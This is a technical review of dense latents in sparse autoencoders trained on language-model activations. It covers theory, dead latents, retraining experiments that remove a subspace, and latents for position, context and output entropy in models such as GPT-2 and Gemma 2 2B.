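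The unstable latents that the same team found in GPT-2 are not evidence of a dense subspace either. They span hundreds of dimensions, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. They also fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half as often as stable latents.

None of the synthetic studies discussed so far combines planted sparse features with a subspace of two or more dimensions that is active on every sample. The effect of such a subspace on recovery therefore has to be estimated from theory and related experiments.

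### The cost in active latents

An opposite pair of latents reconstructs one dense dimension with one active latent per token. A subspace with 24 dense dimensions therefore needs 24 active latents on every token. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, that leaves 40 for everything else.

Covering 24 dimensions with opposite pairs takes 48 latents, but 25 would be enough. In two dimensions, for example, three latents 120° apart can reach every point of the plane, with two active at a time. In general, r + 1 latents can cover r dimensions, but r of them must still be active on a typical token. Each would fire on r/(r + 1) of the tokens, or 96% for 24 dimensions, whereas each latent in an opposite pair fires on half.

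An approximate reconstruction needs far fewer latents, because many of the Gaussian coefficients are small on any given token. The 12 largest of the 24 coefficients account for about 93% of the component's squared length, and the six largest account for about 72%. The number of latents the SAE uses for the subspace therefore depends on how large the subspace's coefficients are compared with those of the sparse features.

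In the example from the first section, about 20 planted features are active on each token, each with a coefficient of 2.25. Suppose the Gaussian signal has a standard deviation of 2 along 24 directions instead of five, which gives it nearly the same total variance as the sparse features. On a typical token, about six of the 24 dense coefficients are larger than 2.25. A TopK SAE with perfect directions and k = 20 would keep those six and drop about six of the 20 sparse features. With k = 32, it could keep all 20 sparse features and the 12 largest dense coefficients.

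The subspace has less effect on the directions that the SAE can learn. A random planted feature in 768 dimensions has only 24/768, or about 3%, of its squared length inside the subspace, so an encoder vector can be perpendicular to the whole subspace and still have a cosine of 0.98 with the feature. An encoder vector that points exactly along the feature picks up noise from the dense signal with a standard deviation of 0.35, about the same as the interference from the other sparse features. In this example, cosine similarity would stay high, and a dense subspace would mainly lower the F1 of firing because the SAE has too few active latents.

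### When a sparsity penalty drops the subspace

An L1 penalty can suppress a dense subspace instead of allocating latents to it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves a version of this for an activation with one stable direction and a Gaussian part spread over r others:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Each of the r coordinates of g has variance 1/r, so the Gaussian part has an average squared length of b² for any r. The fixed dictionary consists of v₁ and the r other axes, so it could represent h exactly. The code z minimises ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where W is the matrix of dictionary directions and the entries of z may be positive or negative.

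Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution shrinks every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to exactly zero. A typical coordinate of the Gaussian part has size b/√r, which falls as r grows, while the amount of shrinkage stays the same. With u = λ√r/(2b) and φ the standard normal density, the theorem bounds the squared length that survives in the code:

E‖z_g‖² ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u

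The bound falls exponentially as r grows. For example, if λ/2 is 0.2b, a direct calculation gives a surviving share of 50% for four dimensions, 16% for 24 and about 1% for 100. A single stable direction with coefficient b would keep 64%.

The result depends on holding the total variance fixed as the dimension r grows, so that each direction carries less of it. If each dimension keeps the same standard deviation, as in the generator above, the surviving share is the same for any r. The theorem also leaves out training, which might align the SAE's directions with the data.

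### How a wide dictionary can make a dense subspace look sparse

Dorrell analyses the case where the loss has an L1 penalty and the dictionary can be as wide as necessary. The penalty is smallest when every active latent points straight at the data point, so one optimal solution in the limit of a very wide dictionary has a separate latent for every data point.

Data points that lie on the same ray from the bias can share a latent. When the L1 penalty is small, the best bias is the geometric median of the data, and the dictionary needs one latent for each ray from that point that contains data. With a larger penalty, the SAE leaves some points near the bias unencoded. Adding a latent can't improve the solution once every reconstruction error is at most λ, where 2λ is the weight of the L1 penalty in Dorrell's loss.

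In Dorrell's test on two-dimensional data shaped like a cross, only four of the 30 available latents became active, one for each arm. In a Gaussian cloud in the same plane, almost every data point lies on its own ray. By the same argument, an SAE with an L1 penalty should keep dividing the plane into narrower sectors as the dictionary grows. With one pair of opposite latents per dimension, the total activation averages 1.60s in two dimensions. It would average only 1.25s if a latent pointed at each data point. In 24 dimensions, these averages are 19.1s and 4.9s.

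A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but training still favors dividing up the subspace, because each active latent not needed there can be used to reconstruct something else. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 reconstructs every activation perfectly but reveals no structure.

A dense subspace with few dimensions can therefore produce latents that look sparse. The table gives the estimated number of latents needed for one active latent to capture 95% of a Gaussian signal's squared length. The estimates assume that the latents divide the directions into equal cones, which is slightly better than is possible in three or more dimensions.

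| Dimensions | Active latents per token with opposite pairs | Latents needed if only one is active | Firing rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 900 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 million | 0.00005% |
| 24 | 24 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Negligible |

In three or more dimensions, each of these latents would fall well below the 10% threshold for a dense latent. They would also have a sharing rate close to 100%, because any direction in the subspace would be close to some latent in every other run. Neither the firing rates nor the sharing rates would show that the signal is dense. To see that, one would have to look at the latents as a group and notice that their decoder directions span only a few dimensions and that every token activates one of them.

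An SAE cannot completely split a 24-dimensional subspace, so it would have to keep several latents active there. A position signal is easier to split because its curve is one-dimensional, even though it bends through 9 to 13 dimensions. In texts of 512 tokens, 32 latents could each cover 16 consecutive positions and fire on about 3% of tokens. These predictions come from an idealised theory, and Dorrell's experiment with the cross did not include a Gaussian subspace.

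### Latents that die because variance is concentrated

A subspace that holds nearly all the variance can leave latents dead even after centring. The clearest case is Evo1, a DNA model in which four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that centring reduced the share of latents dead before training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. TopK caused all the deaths that remained after centring.

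A latent's pre-activation has variance wᵢᵀΣwᵢ, where wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and Σ is the covariance of the activations. If a few components account for almost all of Σ, only latents whose encoder vectors align with those components have high-variance pre-activations. These latents take the top k places on nearly every token.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose all the variance lies in r dimensions and is spread equally among them. On each token, the SAE selects the k latents that project furthest in the direction of that token. A latent is dead if the part of its encoder vector inside the subspace is too short to be selected even on tokens that point exactly its way. The squared length of that part follows a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom, up to a constant factor, so

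P(dead) ≈ P(χ²ᵣ < t_k²)

Here t_k is the same threshold as for the offset, 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents.

| Dimensions with all the variance | Latents dead before training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 24 | Less than 0.01% |

The 79% predicted for four dimensions is close to the 73% measured in Evo1. The model also predicts that the median pre-activation variance of live latents is 2.8 times that of dead ones, and Simon and colleagues measured 2.9. The agreement is partly luck, because Evo1's four components don't have equal variance and the other components can keep some latents from dying.

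Simon and colleagues also tested the cause directly by gradually equalising the variance of Evo1's principal components. The share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% and reached zero well before the variances were fully equal.

Milder cases occur in early layers of ESM3, two other protein models and DINOv3-7B, where 21% to 26% of latents started dead after centring. In all four layers, the effective rank was below 1.5% of the number of dimensions. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring is not enough below 2%, but the boundary is not sharp. A DINOv2 layer with an effective rank of 1.3% had only 2.3% dead latents, and a Stable Diffusion 3.5 layer at 1.8% had none.

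This kind of death therefore requires a subspace with only a few dimensions and nearly all the variance. Position in GPT-2 has roughly the right number of dimensions but only about 7% of the variance, so it should not cause it. A dense subspace with 24 dimensions should not cause it either, even if it held all the variance.

### Low-rank attention outputs

Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs also have many dead latents, but the explanation is less clear. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the effective rank of these outputs is about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. They compute effective rank from standard deviations, whereas Simon and colleagues use variances, which gives lower values.

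In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovered 99% of the language model's performance, while the residual stream needed 97% of its dimensions. The attention output's low rank comes largely from the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, which compresses them into even fewer dimensions. The attention output usually has a lower effective rank than the residual stream, but the reverse was true in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on computer code.

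Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of activation from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of dead latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents at different values of L0.

| Activation | Effective rank, of 4,096 | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
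| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had more dead latents in every comparison within a layer. But effective rank can't fully explain how many latents die. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet 45.7% of latents were dead in one and 0.3% in the other at L0 = 32.

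The mechanism seen in Evo1 is also unlikely to be the cause, since a signal spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions gives random latents nearly equal chances at the start of training. A mean offset may contribute, because these SAEs start with both biases at zero. Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause but suggest that training dynamics or competition between latents may be involved.

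Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts the latents in the directions where the activations vary most:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and compute the principal components.
2. Put the first d_init components in the columns of a matrix V.
3. Project every decoder direction onto their span, W_dec ← VVᵀW_dec.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train as usual.

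With d_init = 768, this almost eliminated dead latents in the main test, on layer 15 with L0 = 50.

| Method | Dead latents, of 32,768 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| Active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 |

Values of d_init between 256 and 2,048 worked well. Projecting onto a random subspace made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from using the data's own directions, not just from starting in fewer dimensions.

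The method sometimes leaves more dead latents than AuxK. In layer 7 it left 5,308 and AuxK left 98, although the method still had lower reconstruction error. It also left more dead latents than AuxK when there were a million latents. Combining it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that skips latents with no gradient, reduced the share of dead latents from 87% under standard training to below 1%. The gains were minimal on the residual stream, where most SAEs are trained.

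Active subspace initialisation may be a poor choice when a dense component with few dimensions holds most of the variance, because it points latents towards that component and away from the sparse features. Simon and colleagues considered it for Evo1, but the default d_init of 768 still leaves a few components dominant and doesn't meaningfully reduce the number of dead latents. Only values of 1 or 2 gave few dead latents, and these start the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane.

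### A floor on reconstruction error

Dense structure could also help explain why reconstruction error stops falling as SAEs get larger. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs includes a term that does not depend on the number of latents:

floor(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k) ≈ 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

This gives an FVU floor of about 0.19 at k = 64 and 0.17 at k = 256. The team did not initially expect a floor above zero, and they suggest it may come from noise or from other kinds of structure in the activations.

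A dense signal spread over hundreds of dimensions, or noise in all of them, would fit these numbers better than a dense subspace of a few dozen dimensions. The smaller subspace uses up active latents, but the SAE can reconstruct it once k is comfortably larger than its dimension. Going from k = 64 to k = 256 adds 192 active latents, enough to represent 24 dense dimensions eight times over, yet lowers the floor by only 11%. If the signal or noise were spread over hundreds of dimensions, each additional active latent could remove only a small part of it.

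## Whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training

An SAE can be expected to learn dense latents if the activations contain a dense subspace. Inferring a dense subspace from dense latents is less safe, because an SAE might also learn them from data that has no dense component. Gao and colleagues suspected that some of the dense latents in their SAEs were by-products of imperfect training. Sun and colleagues later concluded that dense latents reflect an intrinsic property of the residual stream. Their main experiment convincingly shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace of the activations, but it doesn't show that the signals in that subspace are dense.

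### The optimisation-failure conjecture

Gao and colleagues examined by hand the densest latents in SAEs trained in various ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The ten densest often included two whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The one that fired less often always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that such pairs are a symptom of failed optimisation, in which the denser latent sometimes fires when it shouldn't and the other cancels the error.

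Two latents can cancel only if both fire on the same token, and the pairs in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* never do. The encoder also makes it difficult for both to fire together. The SAEs of Gao and colleagues have no separate encoder bias, so two latents with exactly opposite encoder vectors have exactly opposite pre-activations, and at most one can be positive. The pairs that Sun and colleagues measured have nearly opposite encoder vectors. The conjecture could still hold for pairs whose decoder directions are opposite but whose encoder vectors are less closely opposed.

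Theory also provides evidence against the view that dense latents come from SAE training. Dorrell proved that a pair of latents with opposite directions can be the best code for a dense signal. He also derived conditions that every locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, and found that real SAEs satisfy them on their training data. This makes a general failure of optimisation unlikely, although a local optimum can still be poor, and the theory doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

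A different observation by Gao and colleagues is better evidence for an artifact. The third-densest latent in their SAEs always fires on the first token of a text, typically with a value between 14.6 and 14.8. Its values on later tokens are much smaller and show no visible pattern. The latent fires on about 30% of tokens, but first tokens are only 1.6% of the total because the texts were 64 tokens long. Gao and colleagues suggest that the firings on later tokens are interference from other parts of the activation. If so, the latent fires about 19 times as often as the signal it represents.

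Poor interpretability is weaker evidence that dense latents come from SAE training, because latents along arbitrary axes of a dense subspace would be hard to interpret even if the dense signals came from the model. The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* describes dense latents as difficult to interpret and their origin as an open question.

### Can purely sparse data produce dense latents?

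The average firing rate in an SAE is L0 divided by the number of latents. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, a setting Gao and colleagues tried on GPT-2, the average is 25%, so many latents must be dense whatever the data. They found many dense latents at k = 512 and the first signs of them at k = 256. Their explanation is that as k approaches the number of dimensions, here 768, an SAE can do well by using the k highest-variance directions on every token.

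Most SAEs are far from this regime. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, the average firing rate is 0.4%, so dense latents appear only if training concentrates firing in a few latents. Interference alone doesn't do this. In the first section's example, about 20 of 2,000 planted features are active on each token. An SAE with one correct latent per feature and k = 32 would fill the 12 remaining places with whichever latents received the most interference. If interference affects all latents equally, their firing rates rise only from 1% to 1.6%.

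A wrong L0 might also cause latents to mix features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' firings were correlated, and 11 features were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

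At low L0, mixed directions give a lower loss than the planted ones, so the mixing is not a failure of optimisation. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the planted directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88.

But these experiments don't show that a wrong L0 produces dense latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the directions of the learned latents and not how often they fire. The data also aren't purely sparse. The planted features' firing rates fall in equal steps from 34.5% to 5%, so 41 of the 50 features are above the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent.

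Their proof also suggests that mixing features need not make a latent fire more often. Consider two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with two latents that can use only one per sample. Suppose f₁ appears alone with probability P₁ and together with f₂ with probability P₁₂, and each active feature has coefficient m. A latent along f₁ misses f₂ when both are present, which gives an expected error of P₁₂m². A latent halfway between the two features reconstructs those samples perfectly but has an expected error of P₁m²/2 from samples where f₁ is alone. The mixed latent therefore has lower error when P₁₂ is more than half of P₁. In both cases the latent fires on exactly the samples that contain f₁, so mixing changes its direction without making it denser.

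Mixing features in one latent does raise its firing rate in *Broken Latents*, a post on SAEs trained with fewer latents than planted features. The SAE has five latents for 20 features, and its encoder and decoder share the same weights. Two of the features are "children" of a third, the parent, which is always present when either child is. The SAE has no latent for the parent, and each child's latent takes on part of the parent's direction. Each of these latents therefore fires strongly on its own feature and weakly when the parent appears alone.

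The post doesn't give their firing rates, but we can estimate them from the set-up. If the planted rates rise in equal steps to 30%, the children appear on 9% and 12% of samples, and the parent on about 36%, including its forced appearances. A latent that fires whenever the parent is present would be three or four times as dense as the feature it mainly represents. However, the parent is itself dense, so this example shows one dense feature making two latents dense rather than density arising from sparse data.

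A latent that mixes several features, and responds to nothing else, can fire only on tokens where at least one of them is present. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, the latent has to respond to at least 11 of them to pass the 10% threshold.

SAEs with too few latents might learn such combinations. The recommended SAE in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench has 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features, which encourages latents to mix features. As L0 rose, latents fired more often both when their feature was present and when it was absent. Even at the highest L0 they tried, 45, the average latent fired on only 1.1% of samples. Some planted features fire on up to 40% of samples, so any dense latents the SAE learned could correctly represent those features.

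No published experiment seems to show dense latents arising from data in which every planted feature is sparse, but this could still happen, especially when many correlated features have to share a latent.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested the origin of dense latents on a real model, using the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Their procedure has four steps:

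1. Train a TopK SAE on a billion tokens and find the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Remove the subspace that these latents span from every activation. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, each activation x becomes x − QQᵀx.
3. Train a new SAE on the altered activations.
4. As a control, choose the same number of non-dense latents from the original SAE, remove their subspace instead, and train a third SAE.

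They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and measured firing rates on 100 million tokens from a different dataset. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues show the distributions of firing rates but give no counts, and their descriptions range from "much fewer" to "virtually no" dense latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that no new dense latents appeared in a similar experiment.

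The subspace is probably small. Another SAE trained on the same layer, with about 16,000 latents, had 21 dense latents of one type. These made up 20% of its dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. If most are in opposite pairs, they span between about 50 and 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. Removing such a small part of the space would leave most sparse features almost intact.

The experiment rules out the simplest version of the artifact explanation, that the training procedure produces a certain number of dense latents from any data. If it did, the new SAE, trained the same way, should have learned replacements. The control shows that removing an arbitrary set of latent directions isn't enough to prevent dense latents.

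### What the control leaves open

The control matches the number of latents, but Sun and colleagues do not report matching the variance, and the control probably removes much less of it. A latent that fires with probability p, always with value m, has variance p(1 − p)m². At the same m, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens has about 80 times the variance of one that fires on 0.2%. The control also removes more dimensions, because 100 latents in opposite pairs span only about 50 dimensions, whereas 100 unrelated latents span about 100.

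This matters because high variance might be enough to produce dense latents, as in the large-k solutions that Gao and colleagues describe. The evidence is mixed. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reports that dense latents align with principal directions of variance, but most of the dense latents Sun and colleagues examined do not. A better control would remove enough non-dense directions to lose as much variance as removing the dense ones does.

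Even with matched variance, removing a subspace can identify where an effect comes from, but not whether the signal there is dense. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations, the unstable latents at the top of the importance ranking also largely disappeared, even though the massive activations behind PC1 are rare.

A constant offset could account for some of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequently active latents that point along the SAE's decoder bias. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, latents reconstructed a large offset when the bias learned it too slowly. Setting the dense subspace to zero removes its share of the offset as well as its variation between tokens, so any dense latents that exist only to reconstruct the offset would disappear too. Subtracting only the mean within the subspace would test whether such latents exist, because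 it removes the offset there but keeps the variation.

The dense latents could also be combinations of sparse features, a possibility that Sun and colleagues raise themselves. A calculation shows that their experiment could come out the same way in that case. Suppose 50 perpendicular features each appear on 1% of tokens with the same coefficient, and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. At least one of them is then present on more than 12% of tokens. The direction of their sum,

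s = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₅₀)/√50

has 3.45 times the variance of a single feature's coefficient, because the correlated features add up along it. Every direction within their span that is perpendicular to s has only 0.95 times that variance. An SAE without enough latents for all 50 features would have an incentive to learn one latent along s, and that latent could fire whenever any of them is present.

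Removing s takes away only 2% of each feature's squared length, so the sparse features are nearly unchanged. But no remaining direction overlaps positively with all 50 features, because the overlaps of any vector perpendicular to s add up to zero. The retrained SAE would therefore be much less likely to learn a dense latent, while removing the same number of unrelated directions would not have this effect. The dense latent would disappear, as in Gemma, even though none of the planted features was dense.

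Even on this account, the dense latents would not be pure training noise, because they would reflect sparse features that often occur together in the model's activations. SAE training would combine those features into one latent. A generator would then need to include correlated sparse features rather than a separate dense component.

The result also may not hold in the middle layers, where researchers train most SAEs. It comes from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The number of dense latents rises in the final two layers, and many of the dense latents there relate to the model's output and are absent from earlier layers.

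### Longer training, other seeds and other layers

If dense latents were a temporary stage of training, they should become rarer as training continues. Sun and colleagues tracked their number in each SAE of the experiment and found that it levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed stable. This rules out noise late in training, but the SAEs could still have settled on a wrong solution, as happened in an experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They started training with an L0 of 2, raised it gradually to the correct value of 11, and trained for another 5,000 steps, but many latents remained wrong. When they instead lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE recovered the planted features.

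Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds provides stronger evidence. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents span nearly the same subspace across seeds, while the individual latents differ. Random initialization alone would not repeatedly produce the same subspace, and a real dense subspace with no preferred axes should produce this pattern. However, a systematic bias in training would also recur across seeds, as would a shared direction of correlated sparse features.

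Some individual dense latents recur across SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that the same two latents were the densest in every GPT-2 SAE they examined, and both were related to position in the text. SAEs may repeatedly learn the same directions for position because the position signal has a definite shape.

Sun and colleagues also compared dense subspaces between layers of Gemma 2 2B, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. The subspaces overlapped substantially within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but changed in the last few layers. Each layer has its own SAE, so the overlap is further evidence that separate training runs respond to the same structure.

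Their comparison group is less informative. It consists of 100 random non-dense latents per layer, and the subspaces spanned by these latents were nearly perpendicular between layers. Little overlap is expected whether or not the non-dense latents are real, because two random samples of 100 from about 16,000 latents would contain only 0.6 matching pairs on average, even if every latent had an exact counterpart in the other layer.

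In the first few layers, the number of latents that fire on just over 5% or 10% of tokens jumps from layer to layer, while the number that fire on more than 20% does not. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps to variability in SAE training. Latents that fire on 10% to 20% of tokens are therefore weaker evidence for a dense signal than those that fire more often.

They also do not claim that every dense latent is meaningful. They identified a role for fewer than half of them, mostly in SAEs of one design and size trained on one model. They expect some of the others to be noisy combinations of sparse features, and consider telling these apart from meaningful latents an open problem. They also note that individual latents may not match genuinely dense variables, even where the subspace carries them.

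### The missing test on synthetic data

Repeating the procedure on synthetic activations would help settle the question, because the experimenter would know whether a dense component was present. Two datasets would have identical planted features, all well below the 10% threshold, but only one would also have a planted dense subspace. For each dataset, the experimenter would train an SAE, remove the span of any dense latents and retrain. The experiment should include two controls, one matched for the number of latents and one for variance.

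The dataset with the dense part checks that the method works. Its dense latents should span nearly the same subspace as the planted component, and they should not return after its removal. The purely sparse dataset would then show how to read the result from Gemma:

| Result on purely sparse data | Implication for Gemma |
|---|---|
| No dense latents appear | Its dense latents probably reflect more than ordinary sparse features |
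| Dense latents appear, and new ones replace them after removal | Its dense latents, which were not replaced, probably have another cause |
| Dense latents appear and are not replaced | The experiment cannot distinguish a dense signal from combined sparse features |

The answer may depend on the settings, so the sparse dataset should include correlated features, and the test should cover several L0 values and dictionary sizes. Finding no dense latents at one setting would be only weak evidence that none appear at others.

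Nobody appears to have run this test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator already supports correlated features and adjustable firing rates. Training one of their SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so 24 runs (two datasets, four SAEs per dataset and three seeds) would take six to eight hours at one setting.

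## What dense latents encode

Finding out what dense latents respond to is another way to judge whether they reflect signals in the model. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using a released SAE with about 16,000 latents for each layer. They gave each class an automatic test with a cut-off chosen for illustration, and they don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed several tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted most.

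### Position in the text

Position latents respond to how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. To find them, Sun and colleagues recorded activations on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and took the dot product of each activation with a latent's decoder direction. They computed the rank correlation between this value and the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, whether or not the relationship is linear. They counted a latent as a position latent if its correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

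Latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the network, while those for paragraphs and sentences were prominent only before layer 10. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond when the team inserted extra newlines, so it seems to respond to real paragraph breaks rather than to the newline character.

The cut-off is fairly low, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. By the earlier estimate, position makes up roughly 7% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, so a random direction there could typically reach a correlation of about √0.07, or 0.26. Nobody has published the same figure for Gemma. But the position latents stood out clearly from the other dense latents, which suggests that the exact cut-off matters little. Sentence latents are harder to separate from paragraph latents, because newlines and full stops tend to occur together.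 The test also uses the whole projection onto the latent's direction, including tokens where the latent is inactive, so it shows what the direction encodes, not when the latent fires.

Gao and colleagues found two recurring position latents in GPT-2. One fires on about 40% of tokens, more strongly on later ones. The other fires on about 35%, more strongly on earlier ones, but not on the first token. If the two are opposite ends of one axis and never fire together, they cover about 75% of tokens. The remaining quarter would be positions in the middle, where the signal is too weak to be among the k largest values. This fits the team's suggestion that TopK suppresses the lower values of both latents.

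Position doesn't always produce dense latents. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied the input to GPT-2's first layer, where each activation is exactly the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so they could run every combination of token and position through an SAE with 24,576 latents. About 50 latents responded to position and barely depended on the token. Each fired over a short range of positions, except that the first few positions had latents of their own. Theory predicts that a wide dictionary will split a smooth curve among many latents in this way. The SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so if one of these latents fires at each position, their average firing rate is only about 2%. A search for latents with firing rates above 10% would miss nearly all of them.

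The same SAE also shows how a dense signal can disrupt sparse latents. On texts longer than 128 tokens, latents for early positions fired again at late ones, and some token latents fired on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" fired on "leep". Chughtai and Lau attribute this partly to interference from position vectors that were absent from the SAE's training data. The problem may be specific to models like GPT-2 that learn a separate vector for each position. SAEs trained on Pythia, which introduces position through attention, don't seem to have it.

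Position signals also appear in different kinds of models. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) describes latents whose values correlate with relative position in a written molecular formula, again mostly in early layers. Some respond only to particular tokens, such as carbon atoms late in the formula. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the number of characters so far in a line and for the line's total width. The model combines them to estimate how much room is left before it must start a new line.

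### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text. A latent that fired at random on 30% of tokens would have runs averaging 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 tokens, so frequency alone doesn't explain the long runs. Within an opposite pair, the active latent often switches when the topic changes, but the topics differ from text to text. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

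Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents and tested them by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it generates text:

1. Take a text of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases on which each latent of the pair fires.
2. Let Gemma continue the text without steering, and have another language model judge which latent's phrases the continuation resembles more, or whether this is unclear.
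3. Remove the pair's own signal from the activations, add one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength, and judge the new continuation. Repeat with the other latent.
4. Among the cases in which steering changed the verdict, count the share that changed in the intended direction.

A pair passes if this share is above 75%. Two of the best pairs, in layers 12 and 13, scored 76.5% and 81.5%. If steering had no consistent effect, about half the changes would be in the intended direction. The analysis includes only pairs with at least 40 changes, and 30 or more out of 40 would be in that direction by chance for about one in 1,000 pairs. Steering therefore probably has the intended effect for the pairs that pass, even though the team tested many pairs.

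To test whether the meaning depends on the text, they also judged continuations against phrases from other texts that activate the same latents. Across 11 pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% with phrases from the same text to 53–80% with phrases from other texts. Automatic explanations were also vaguer when they were based on phrases from several texts. For one latent, the explanations changed from mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet to references to named entities.

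These numbers are weaker evidence for binding than they seem. A continuation usually stays on its own text's topic, so it often won't resemble anything in phrases from unrelated texts, even if the latent has one general meaning. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out such a meaning. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with known, fixed meanings would show how much of the increase comes from the change of topic alone.

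The results could also arise without any binding mechanism. If many topic features share a low-dimensional subspace, and a pair of opposite latents covers an arbitrary axis through it, almost every topic will have a positive or negative component along that axis. In a text with one topic on each side, the two latents would separate the topics, and steering along the axis would favour one of them. In another text, the same pair would separate two topics unrelated to the first two. Steering with random directions from the same subspace would test this explanation. If it is right, they should work about as well as the latents' own directions.

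### Uncertainty about the next token

Some dense latents carry signals that barely affect which token the model ranks highest. The unembedding matrix W_U turns a transformer's final activation into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and some directions in the activation have almost no effect on the logits. Sun and colleagues took the ten singular vectors of W_U with the smallest effect and measured what fraction of the length of each latent's encoder vector lies in the subspace these vectors span. They count a latent as this type if the fraction is above 0.2.

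In layer 25, the last layer, only 0.4% of latents (about 66) passed. Three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the SAE's dense latents. The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, since a random encoder vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a fraction of about √(10/2304), or 0.07. This fits the finding in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that dense latents reconstruct part of the unembedding matrix's space.

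A signal with no direct effect on the logits can still affect the model's confidence. Before the unembedding, a step called RMSNorm rescales every activation to a standard length. Write the final activation as y + n, where n lies in the subspace that W_U nearly ignores and y is perpendicular to it. Up to a constant factor and RMSNorm's learned weights, the logits are then

W_U y / √(‖y‖² + ‖n‖²)

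A longer n shrinks all the logits, which spreads the probability more evenly over the vocabulary and so raises the entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. An n as long as y divides every logit by about 1.4.

Sun and colleagues tested this by fixing the activation's component along a latent's decoder direction at a constant value. For some latents, this changed the output entropy much more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The largest effect came from one latent in an opposite pair whose combined value also correlates strongly with entropy. Removing the pair's signal lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts. The effect became much smaller when the team kept RMSNorm's scaling factor at its original value, so most of the effect seems to pass through the rescaling.

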